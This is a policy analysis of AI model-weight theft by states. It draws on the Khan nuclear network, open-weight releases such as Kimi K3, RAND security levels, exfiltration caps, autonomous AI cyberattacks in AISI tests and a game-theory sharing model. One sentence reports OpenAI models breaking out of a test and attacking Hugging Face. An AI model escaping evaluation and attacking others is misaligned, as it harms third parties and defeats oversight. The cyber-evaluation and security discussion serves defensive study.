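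Libya placed the largest order. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), it wanted a plant of 10,000 centrifuges, for which Khan had to buy or make about a million parts. His network took over a factory in Malaysia to make many of them. In October 2003, American and Italian authorities removed five containers of these parts from the ship BBC China in Taranto, Italy, and two months later Libya publicly gave up its weapons programmes. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* concludes that the network had overreached. The CIA knew about the shipment because it had penetrated the Malaysian company. A supplier with fewer customers and smaller orders might have lasted longer.

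Khan sold for profit, but in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that governments rarely help others towards nuclear weapons for money. A state that could invade another can no longer do so once the other has the bomb, so states with the power to invade lose most from the spread of nuclear weapons. Weaker states may even gain if the spread constrains a stronger rival. Kroenig expects a state to help another if it could not invade the other anyway, shares an enemy with it, and does not depend on a superpower for its own security. France, for example, gave Israel sensitive nuclear assistance from 1959 to 1965.

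The pattern has exceptions. The historian Wellerstein, reviewing Kroenig's book, points out that the Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme substantially until the two fell out, and that the United States essentially accepted that British work on the Manhattan Project would lead to a British bomb.

Kroenig's conditions suggest that a stolen model is more likely to be passed on by a state such as North Korea, which shares an enemy with Iran and does not rely on Washington for protection. Japan or the United Arab Emirates would risk far more by passing on an American model than they could gain. Kroenig's theory covers governments, however, and Pakistani accounts describe Khan as a rogue operator. A rogue official with a copy of a model would be harder to stop than Khan was, because he could pass it on without manufacturing or shipping anything.

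The comparison starts to fail here, because the authorities could seize centrifuge parts at a port but would have to find a stolen model among all the other data crossing the internet. They would do better to look for the chips, which still have to be physically shipped.

A model is also easier for its recipients to use than nuclear technology. A country with the right chips and a few competent engineers could run a stolen model within weeks, whereas RUSI reports that much of what Khan sent to Libya barely left its packing crates. Some accounts blame the weakness of the Libyan state. People still argue about how much Khan's help mattered even for Iran and North Korea, which have made a lot of progress since. But Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* finds that sensitive transfers are an important determinant of nuclear proliferation, so Libya may have been unusually bad at using what it bought.

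In other ways models are less worrying than centrifuges. Iran got centrifuge drawings and samples in the late 1980s and has developed at least ten types of centrifuge since then, but a stolen AI model falls behind the free ones within months. Even a small nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion for decades, and no AI model is known to do that. A seller of stolen weights also has to compete with free models, whereas Libya had no lawful alternative to Khan. The CIA thought he had charged Libya $100 million, and the Libyans told American officials they had thought the price was $200 million.

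### What Kimi K3 made available

Open-weight release is by far the largest lawful channel for spreading capability, and Kimi K3 is the best-documented recent example. Moonshot conceded at launch that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Before the weights came out, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the model could attack computers. They published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

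ExploitBench tests how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. The most capable closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

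The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it access to the network.

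Real networks are harder to attack, since this one had no defenders and a deliberately planted route through it. The comparison also slightly overstates what ordinary customers could do with the closed models, because the testers had switched off safeguards that those customers face. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The model Moonshot released openly in July was competent but second-rate at hacking. By November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, could match a closed model from June on AISI's better-defended networks, which suggests that open release now spreads serious cyber ability within months.

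Moonshot AI's licence does little to slow this spread, because it lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model. A business that hosts the model for others needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million a year, but a ministry can use the model internally without paying or asking permission.

### Selling what surrounds a free model

In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare, Sharma (2026) argues that China gives model weights away to sell related products and services. Alibaba's free Qwen models bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. Large companies that want to host Kimi K3 have to negotiate with Moonshot, whose revenue from hosted access has reportedly tripled since the release. DeepSeek published a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the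 day it came out in spring 2026.

Sharma compares this to the way China sold telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without the demands for economic liberalisation that Western lenders made. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it later split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei, another Chinese company, to regain some bargaining power. Sharma thinks countries that adopt Chinese models will similarly depend on China, mainly because they will need the next release.

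So far there is better evidence of China's intentions than of the results. Sharma accepts that nobody can repossess a downloaded model, that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that a ministry that could switch to an American model next quarter isn't really dependent. Developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese models. American companies also use free models to attract paying customers.

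Apart from any sales to foreign governments, Chinese companies also gain from publishing their models because developers around the world improve them, which partly makes up for having fewer chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* puts the 2025 AI spending of America's four biggest technology firms at $350 billion or more, and that of comparable Chinese firms at under $40 billion.

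Whichever motive matters more, a publisher gives up less influence than it seems to, because it still controls its next model after losing control of the one it released.

### More holders, less reason to steal

Open-weight release supports the fifth premise and weakens the first. It gives near-frontier ability to states and criminals who could never have stolen it, and it lowers what any state would pay or risk for a closed model. Defenders benefit too. When OpenAI models broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, the company used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

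A free model three months behind the frontier removes most of the gain from stealing a closed one and most of the customers for a stolen copy. This applies mainly to dependent states, which were already less likely to attempt a theft. China's government gains no advantage over the United States from models that Chinese companies have released to everyone. It still lacks whatever American laboratories have not released, and open-weight models reduce its interest in that only by narrowing the gap with the frontier.

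The protection also disappears quickly if closed models pull further ahead of open ones. A lead of six months instead of three would quadruple the gain from theft. A sudden jump in one field would have a similar effect in that field, even if open models kept up in everything else.

If China stopped publishing open-weight models, states could keep the ones they had already downloaded, but those would become outdated. The best alternative would soon be an American open-weight model about six months behind the frontier, and a theft would be worth $1.2 billion to the trillion-dollar country instead of $0.3 billion. If American companies stopped too, the alternative would no longer improve. A stolen model with a three-month lead would then keep its whole advantage, worth $2.5 billion a year for as long as the freeze lasted.

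Some governments could lose access to the Chinese models even if China kept publishing them. In September, Sharma reported that Washington was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore find that, as a fallback, open-weight models are both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

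Beijing has not decided how open to be with China's AI models. In July its officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In a speech later that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing but also demanded security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against paying attention only to the call for openness.

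The export rules China proposed in October would not restrict most publishing and would exempt technology that is already public. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration they needed to release models openly. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks later.

But the same draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require permission to export technology that helps find software flaws. China's commerce ministry said it was worried about such tools reaching non-state groups. Beijing could therefore continue releasing good general models while withholding their strongest cyber abilities. Dependent states would keep a cheap fallback for translation and office work but lose it for cyber defence, where the newest models are most useful to them.

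## Protecting model weights against states

Dependent states have little reason to steal models when free ones are nearly as good as closed ones. A state close behind the frontier still wants what the leading laboratories have not released, so those laboratories have to guard their weights against some of the best-funded attackers. Most discussion of how to protect weights starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

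### Nine kinds of attack and five kinds of attacker

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. Four are digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, compromising passwords and other credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual routes into data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence (working through people). Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real organisations. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because an attacker could bribe an engineer to get the weights even if the company's software were perfect.

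RAND then describes five levels of attacker and a security level to match each.

| Level | Whom it should stop | The attacker's resources | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Software updates, multifactor login, basic limits on access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage, outside security reviews |
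| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Few people near the weights, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight layers |

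Each level includes the defences of the levels below it. If each layer of defence stops half the attackers who reach it, a quarter of attackers get past two layers, 6 per cent past four and 0.4 per cent past eight. Real layers are seldom that independent, since a senior insider might get past several at once.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about every higher level. RAND describes its lists of measures as rough benchmarks, not a compliance standard. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

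### How a model's value sets the level it needs

RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-level ones. A state has to choose its targets, so the more it would pay for a model, the more of its capacity it will devote to stealing one.

The table uses the gains calculated earlier for an imaginary trillion-dollar country and for a near rival. These examples illustrate how likely an operation must be to succeed before it is worth its cost, leaving aside any punishment.

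| What the thief would gain | $10 million operation | $1 billion operation |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion (a three-month lead) | 3% | Never worthwhile |
| $5 billion (a twelve-month lead) | 0.2% | 20% |
| $50 billion (a better chance of winning a race) | 0.02% | 2% |

Even a short lead can justify an ordinary state operation, so SL3 is too low for any closed model that a capable state wants. Only a very valuable model justifies an operation on the scale that SL5 is meant to stop. The true thresholds are probably lower because, as RAND points out, states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so an additional operation costs much less than one built from scratch.

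In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5. They mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to get more and more of a model's value from using it internally instead of selling access.

### What the main measures stop

A company first has to know where its weights are. RAND considers keeping all copies on a few monitored systems a precondition for most other controls, because an attacker can avoid those systems' defences by stealing one forgotten copy from a badly protected server.

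Cutting the number of people with access has a similar effect. Suppose each authorised person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of leaking the weights. With 2,000 people the chance of a leak is about 18 per cent a year, and with 30 it is 0.3 per cent. This understates the risk for the smaller group, because a spy service with only 30 people to target can give each of them a lot of attention. Some of RAND's experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A company that restricts access can still let researchers use the model through software that gives them answers but no way to copy the weights.

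A cap on outgoing data hinders a thief who has already got in, because the weights are a huge file and the model's answers are tiny. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so sending them out through a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about 144 days. The same connection could carry some 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for about a thousand people to read answers at once. Serving a million simultaneous users would require a connection a thousand times as fast, which could transmit the weights in three and a half hours. The developer could divide those users among many small sites with low caps, but it would then have many more copies of the weights to guard.

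RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such caps were extremely useful and easy to live with, or useless and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests both sides could be right, since a cap suits a research group much better than a public service. Thiergart and colleagues propose building the limit into the physical boundary of each "weight enclave", the isolated group of machines that can read the weights, so that it holds even if every other defence fails.

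Encryption normally protects a file only in storage or in transit. A chip has to read the weights to use them, and someone who controls the host computer might copy them at that point. With confidential computing, the weights reach the chip encrypted and are readable only inside it, which protects them from an attacker who has taken over the host computer or tapped the cables between chips.

Nearly all of RAND's experts saw confidential computing as the best next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty leaders from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. The chips still have security gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell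 chips depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and manufacturers' security claims don't cover attackers with physical access to the hardware.

Vetting and supervision address the risk from staff who need access. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers. Those in the top tiers are interviewed, along with their references, and accept close monitoring and restrictions on what they do after they leave. Two people have to authorise any critical operation on the weights, so a planted employee would need an accomplice. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can do this well enough without government help.

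An isolated facility has no connection to outside networks, so nobody can get in from abroad over the internet alone. The SL5 draft adds shielding to keep equipment from emitting readable signals, and entry chambers that stop one person from slipping in behind another. These measures can still fail. RAND lists digital access to isolated networks as one of its attack vectors, and Iran's nuclear programme as one of its examples of well-defended organisations that attackers breached.

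A model that serves customers can't be isolated from them. RAND exempts models in commercial use from full isolation and says that protecting them at SL5 needs more research. The isolated network in the SL5 draft covers only development, training and a company's internal use. Fortunately, a company can isolate an unreleased model, which is the one a near rival wants most, though the model becomes harder to protect once it goes on sale.

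### Why know-how is harder to contain than a file

A rival that can't get the weights may go after the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply RAND's framework to these methods and count 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of these vectors apply only to the methods, mainly because people can describe methods to one another.

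Weights are stored in a few large files that a company can lock up, but algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of these insights away. Even a very valuable idea can be simple enough to leak this way. An overheard phone call could have revealed the transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

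The twenty experts consulted worried most about spies gathering information from people, including employees who say too much at conferences or parties. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed credentials and careless handling of departing staff.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At the second of their five levels, the company informally shares secrets only with the teams that need to know them. At the fourth, it separates compartments with encryption and restricts travel, remote work and social media. At the fifth, nobody works in more than one of the most secret compartments, all the work happens on approved sites, and some staff may have to live there. That would be hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

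Stolen know-how can also stay useful for several generations of models. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A close rival short of chips would gain a lot from learning the next such improvement.

### What developers promise and what the law requires

Companies have publicly committed to security well below SL5. IFP, an American think tank, pointed out in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee, let alone a state. OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

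Anthropic's 2025 standard for its most capable models was stricter. It covered criminal groups and most insiders, but explicitly excluded states that specifically target the company. All three companies may have changed their plans since then, but Anthropic still conceded in its August 2026 risk report that skilled state hackers might breach its security.

Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement suggests that the companies take the threat seriously, but it did not commit either company to the draft's requirements.

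Existing laws require less than RAND recommends. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Neither law specifies a RAND level or explicitly requires companies to be able to withstand a foreign intelligence service. NIST, the US federal standards agency, has been drafting security controls for AI systems, but its guidance is generally voluntary for private companies.

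IFP gives two reasons why companies spend less on security than the public would want. A company bears only part of the damage if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

### What strong security costs

Only code that the company has tested and signed may run inside a weight enclave, so researchers have to wait before trying new ideas on the full model. The SL5 draft also requires each enclave to stay in a single building. To transfer more data between buildings than the cap allows, developers would have to carry it on encrypted drives. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues can only speculate about alternatives, such as carrying the drives across once a day.

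Suppose these rules slow a leading laboratory's research by 10 per cent, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If it is three months ahead and a theft of its weights and methods would erase that lead, the rules are worthwhile only if they lower the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 40 percentage points. If it is twelve months ahead, 10 points are enough. A company with a small lead has less reason to slow down for security because it has less to lose. A government could make all its companies follow the same rules so that none would fall behind the others, but a foreign rival would still gain on all of them.

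The calculation assumes the slowdown is certain. But RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how much such measures would cost and how much they would help, and nobody has tested them by running a frontier laboratory at SL5.

It is risky to wait until a model is obviously worth stealing, because the strongest measures take years to prepare. Chipmakers need years to add security features to their designs, and secure buildings and vetting programmes are also slow to set up. The non-profit SL5 Task Force, which published the draft standard, wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will outperform the best human researchers in 2027, that timetable would be too late for the first models that most need SL5.

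IFP wants the US government to build the secure data centres, starting with small pilots that run models but do not train them. It expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, several times the price of a 100,000-chip cluster, so few companies would pay for them on their own.

### Weights in foreign data centres

Developers have good commercial reasons to run models abroad, such as serving governments that want their data kept in the country and getting electricity sooner. A local data centre also reassures a customer that fears losing access, because the host government could keep the hardware.

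That hold also makes the weights harder to protect. Every foreign site adds another copy of the weights, more staff and more suppliers, and the government there has its own police and spies. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that security is much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. The attack vectors it lists include armed break-ins and military takeovers.

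A host government on good terms with the supplier would be foolish to seize a data centre, since it would lose access to every future model. If the supplier had already cut it off, it would have less to lose. The developer would then want to rely on confidential computing to protect the weights, but chip manufacturers don't claim that it protects against unlimited physical access to the machines, which the host government would have.

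Suppose a foreign site earns a developer $500 million a year in profit but adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance that a close rival gets an unreleased model worth $50 billion to that rival. If the developer's country would lose as much as the rival gained, the expected loss from the site is $1 billion a year, twice the profit. Because the company collects the profit while the country as a whole bears most of the loss, the company may want to build the site when its government shouldn't allow it.

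For a model already on sale and only three months ahead of the free ones, the same 2 points would be worth only about $6 million a year to a trillion-dollar thief. A developer could therefore reasonably serve its released models from abroad and keep the unreleased ones at home. The exception is a released model with a dangerous specialty, such as breaking into networks, which might be worth far more to a thief than its general lead suggests.

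### When AI does the attacking

RAND drew up its security levels when an attack took skilled people a long time. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

The network, which AISI called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no deliberately planted way in.

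| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, the best model in the world had finished a much easier AISI network in only three of ten attempts.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The $168 covers only use of the model, not the work of choosing a target or getting a first foothold. The test also did not include anything like a weight enclave.

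Still, $168 is within the budget RAND assumes for an amateur, and the $10,000 it assumes for a hacker at the next level would pay for about 60 such runs. If a model can do work that used to take a team of professionals, the measures RAND chose in 2024 to stop a crime syndicate may now stop only weaker attackers. RAND did warn that its estimates described what was feasible at the time and could change a lot.

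Other evidence, though limited, points to the same trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. If the faster pace held, models would complete tasks about 34 times as long, at the same success rate, in two years, about when the SL5 Task Force hopes to have SL5 ready.

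*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that works for AI developers, describes harder tests in which models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category, so the best human teams probably still have skills that the models lack.

An attacker also needs such a model without its safeguards. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Users can remove the refusals from open-weight models, and the best of these will match GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber ability around the middle of 2027 if they stay six to seven months behind. A state that had stolen Astra's weights wouldn't have to wait, and could use them to help steal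 the next model.

AI helps much less with the parts of an operation that involve people and buildings, such as carrying a drive out of a guarded building, than with finding flaws in software. But if AI lets a state spend less on hacking, the state has more money left to recruit insiders.

A developer has its newest model before anyone else, so it can have the model attack the company's network and fix the weaknesses it finds before release. IFP expects defenders generally to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they need approvals and coordination, but a company guarding its own network should adopt them faster than a hospital or a power grid. Cheap attacks are also a reason to use protections that don't depend on flawless software, such as physical limits on outgoing data.

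### Whether a top state can be stopped

Some of the experts RAND interviewed said that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, while others thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches, which favors the more pessimistic view. RAND itself doubts that standard products and practices can protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. IFP says that no existing facility could defend frontier models from such a state while making full use of them.

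Security can be worth paying for even if it only delays theft, because a stolen model loses its advantage as others catch up. For the trillion-dollar country, stealing a model with a twelve-month lead is worth $5 billion if done immediately, $2.8 billion after three months and $1.25 billion after six, so a delay of half the lead removes three-quarters of the gain.

A weakness of this argument is that defences that only slow the first break-in would not delay later thefts. Most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, according to RAND, and a state that already has a spy or a hidden program inside a company needs no extra time to reach each new model.

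A cap on outgoing data delays every theft, which makes the stolen model less valuable even if nobody notices the theft. If the weights take 144 days to leave, a model with a three-month lead is worthless by the time the thief has all of it, and the gain from a twelve-month lead falls from $5 billion to $1.8 billion.

Delay is less useful against a near rival that wants to speed up its own research, and it does little to protect methods that stay useful for years. For those cases, the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI above every technical measure. Deterrence is a job for governments, whereas some of the other recommendations, such as more security testing and auditing, would bring business to Irregular, which employs three of the paper's twelve authors.

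Imperfect security also reduces the number of possible thieves. A company that reached SL4 would withstand most operations by even the leading states. To steal its weights, those states would have to use one of their few top-priority operations and give up another target.

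## Whether denying or sharing access reduces the incentive to steal

Better security makes theft harder, but a producer state could also try to make theft less worthwhile. If a lagging state had good lawful access, a stolen model would add little to what it already had. But access could also help a rival catch up. Advocates of sharing access often disagree with advocates of denying it because they have different buyers in mind.

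### Two claims about access

The argument for sharing access is that denying it makes theft more valuable. Suppose the imaginary trillion-dollar country could steal an unreleased model three months ahead of anything on sale. Its gain would depend on which models it could otherwise use lawfully.

| Lawful alternative | Lead from the theft | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to the newest released models | 3 months | $0.3 billion |
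| Open-weight models three months behind those | 6 months | $1.25 billion |
| A model one year behind those | 15 months | $7.8 billion |

Hosted access would remove three-quarters of the gain from stealing a model for a country that otherwise relies on good open-weight models, and 96 per cent for one whose alternative is a year old. These reductions depend on the producer state being willing to serve the country, and on the country believing that the service will last and wanting roughly the same things from a stolen model as a hosted one could provide.

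The case for denial is that customers can use access against the seller. They can train competing models on the model's answers, speed up their own research with coding agents, or use it for military planning. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China to gain leverage and time to manage risks. Denial extends the lead only if the rival lacks good substitutes and can't get access some other way, and the extra time helps only if the leader uses it well.

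The Claude copying campaigns complicate the case for both denying and sharing access. If the September advisory is right, the restrictions on access had serious gaps, but the Chinese companies that got in used Claude to improve their own models rather than replace them.

East Germany's record is just as mixed. It spied hardest on the electronics that the Western embargo kept from it, as one would expect if denying access encourages theft. But it still fell further behind, which was the purpose of the embargo.

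### Which buyers access would satisfy

A dependent state mainly wants a working service, so reliable hosted access should reduce its interest in theft. But the June directive gave such states reason to doubt that hosted access would be reliable.

But most of the states that producers are willing to serve were already unlikely to steal. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main American services, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria in January 2025. Several of those governments have the motive and the hackers to steal a model, and no American administration is likely to offer them a guarantee.

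American policy already combines sharing with denial. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* proposes that the government finance AI exports to make American systems the global default and reduce Chinese influence, so any effect on theft would be a by-product.

Hosted access does much less to satisfy a near rival, which has to fear that its main competitor will monitor its use or cut it off, and which would still not get the unreleased models. In the earlier example, the leader's newest model was worth $50 billion to a near rival because it raised the rival's chance of finishing first. Selling the rival an older model would leave most of its motive to steal the newest one in place, and might bring it close enough for a theft to decide the race. Denying access to such a buyer looks safer, unless the leader can get some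 restraint from the rival in return for access.

### A model of sharing in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a working paper, uses game theory to analyze when a leader could persuade a laggard to leave a dangerous technology race. It is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which shares civilian nuclear knowledge and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons.

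The model has two states, each with a stock of basic AI knowledge measured in units. In each period, a state can pay for research, which gives it some chance of discovering another unit. Research may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI". The first state to make that discovery wins a prize in every later period, and the other suffers a continuing loss.

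At the end of each period, the leader can give the laggard some of its knowledge. Shared knowledge causes no new failures, because the leader has already tested it.

The states split the benefit of knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the benefit of knowledge only it has. Suppose each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, and the leader has 12 units, 10 of which the laggard also has. Each state gets 4.5 from the 10 units they both have, and the leader gets another 1.8 from its extra two, for a total of 6.3. If the leader discovers a thirteenth unit and shares nothing, its income rises to 7.2. If it makes that discovery but gives the laggard an eleventh unit, its income rises only to 6.75, while the laggard's rises from 4.5 to 4.95.

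The leader might accept that sacrifice if the laggard did no research. Under the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the leader hands over one older unit of knowledge whenever it discovers a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to what they would have done without a deal, which is usually to race. While the deal lasts, the leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gains knowledge without doing research, and both suffer fewer failures.

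If basic knowledge is worth little compared with the costs of research and failures, the states can avoid a race whenever the laggard is far enough behind, because it either gives up on its own or accepts a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

If basic knowledge is worth more, the laggard will keep researching no matter how far behind it is, unless the leader shares. When the prize for finishing first is also high, a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. The paper calls this the Goldilocks effect. The table shows one of the paper's numerical examples.

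| Gap | Would the leader share? | Would the laggard stop? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Yes | No | Race |
| 2 units | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 units or more | No | Yes | Race |

A laggard one unit behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. A leader three units ahead will probably win anyway, so it prefers to keep its discoveries. In this example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. When Stafford and Trager reduced that to 1, no gap produced a deal, because the leader no longer feared losing enough to share. Higher stakes can therefore make agreement easier, but no gap produces a deal if basic knowledge is too valuable.

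### Why payments can fail where sharing works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but then the gap would keep growing. Eventually the laggard would be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader would stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and start racing shortly before that point. The leader would foresee that and stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the states never make the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

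Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off, sharing works and payments fail. In some other cases, only payments work.

They mention in a footnote that the leader could also compensate the laggard with hosted access to its technology through an API. In their model, this resembles a payment. The laggard benefits from the leader's AI models but doesn't learn how to build them, so its threat to resume racing weakens each year. The leader's promise of hosted access might therefore be least credible when the laggard has given up the most to get it.

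Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, though it can't make full use of its discoveries without revealing them, and any failure exposes it. A deal can still hold, for instance if failures are costly or transformative AI is far away. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader hands over a unit on a fixed schedule. That deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing looks the same as a cheating one. Stafford and Trager still expect real agreements to need some way of detecting large-scale cheating.

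### How well the model fits AI

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. It is hard to say whether that is a Goldilocks gap, because gaps in the model are measured in discoveries instead of months. In the example above, a gap of two units takes five periods to close on average. If a period is a month, the gap is close to the lags measured in 2026, but governments in the example then value a benefit a year away at only 54 per cent of the same benefit today. If a period is a year, the governments are more patient, but the gap is five years.

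The value of finishing first is also in dispute. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to achieve AGI. If he is right, China cares less about finishing first and more about basic AI. In the model, both of these make a deal harder, because Washington has less to fear from a race and neither side wants to forgo the ordinary benefits of research.

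Washington would also have trouble delivering its side of a bargain, because American companies own the knowledge and the government would have to make them give it to Chinese competitors. Older methods would not be much of an inducement, since Chinese companies already publish models about three months behind the frontier. Shared knowledge is also less safe than the model assumes. Even if a leader tests an AI cyber model thoroughly, the recipient can still use it to attack hospitals.

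Monitoring may also be harder than the model suggests. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), nobody can yet put an upper limit on what an AI system can do, so an inspector could not certify that a system lacks a forbidden ability.

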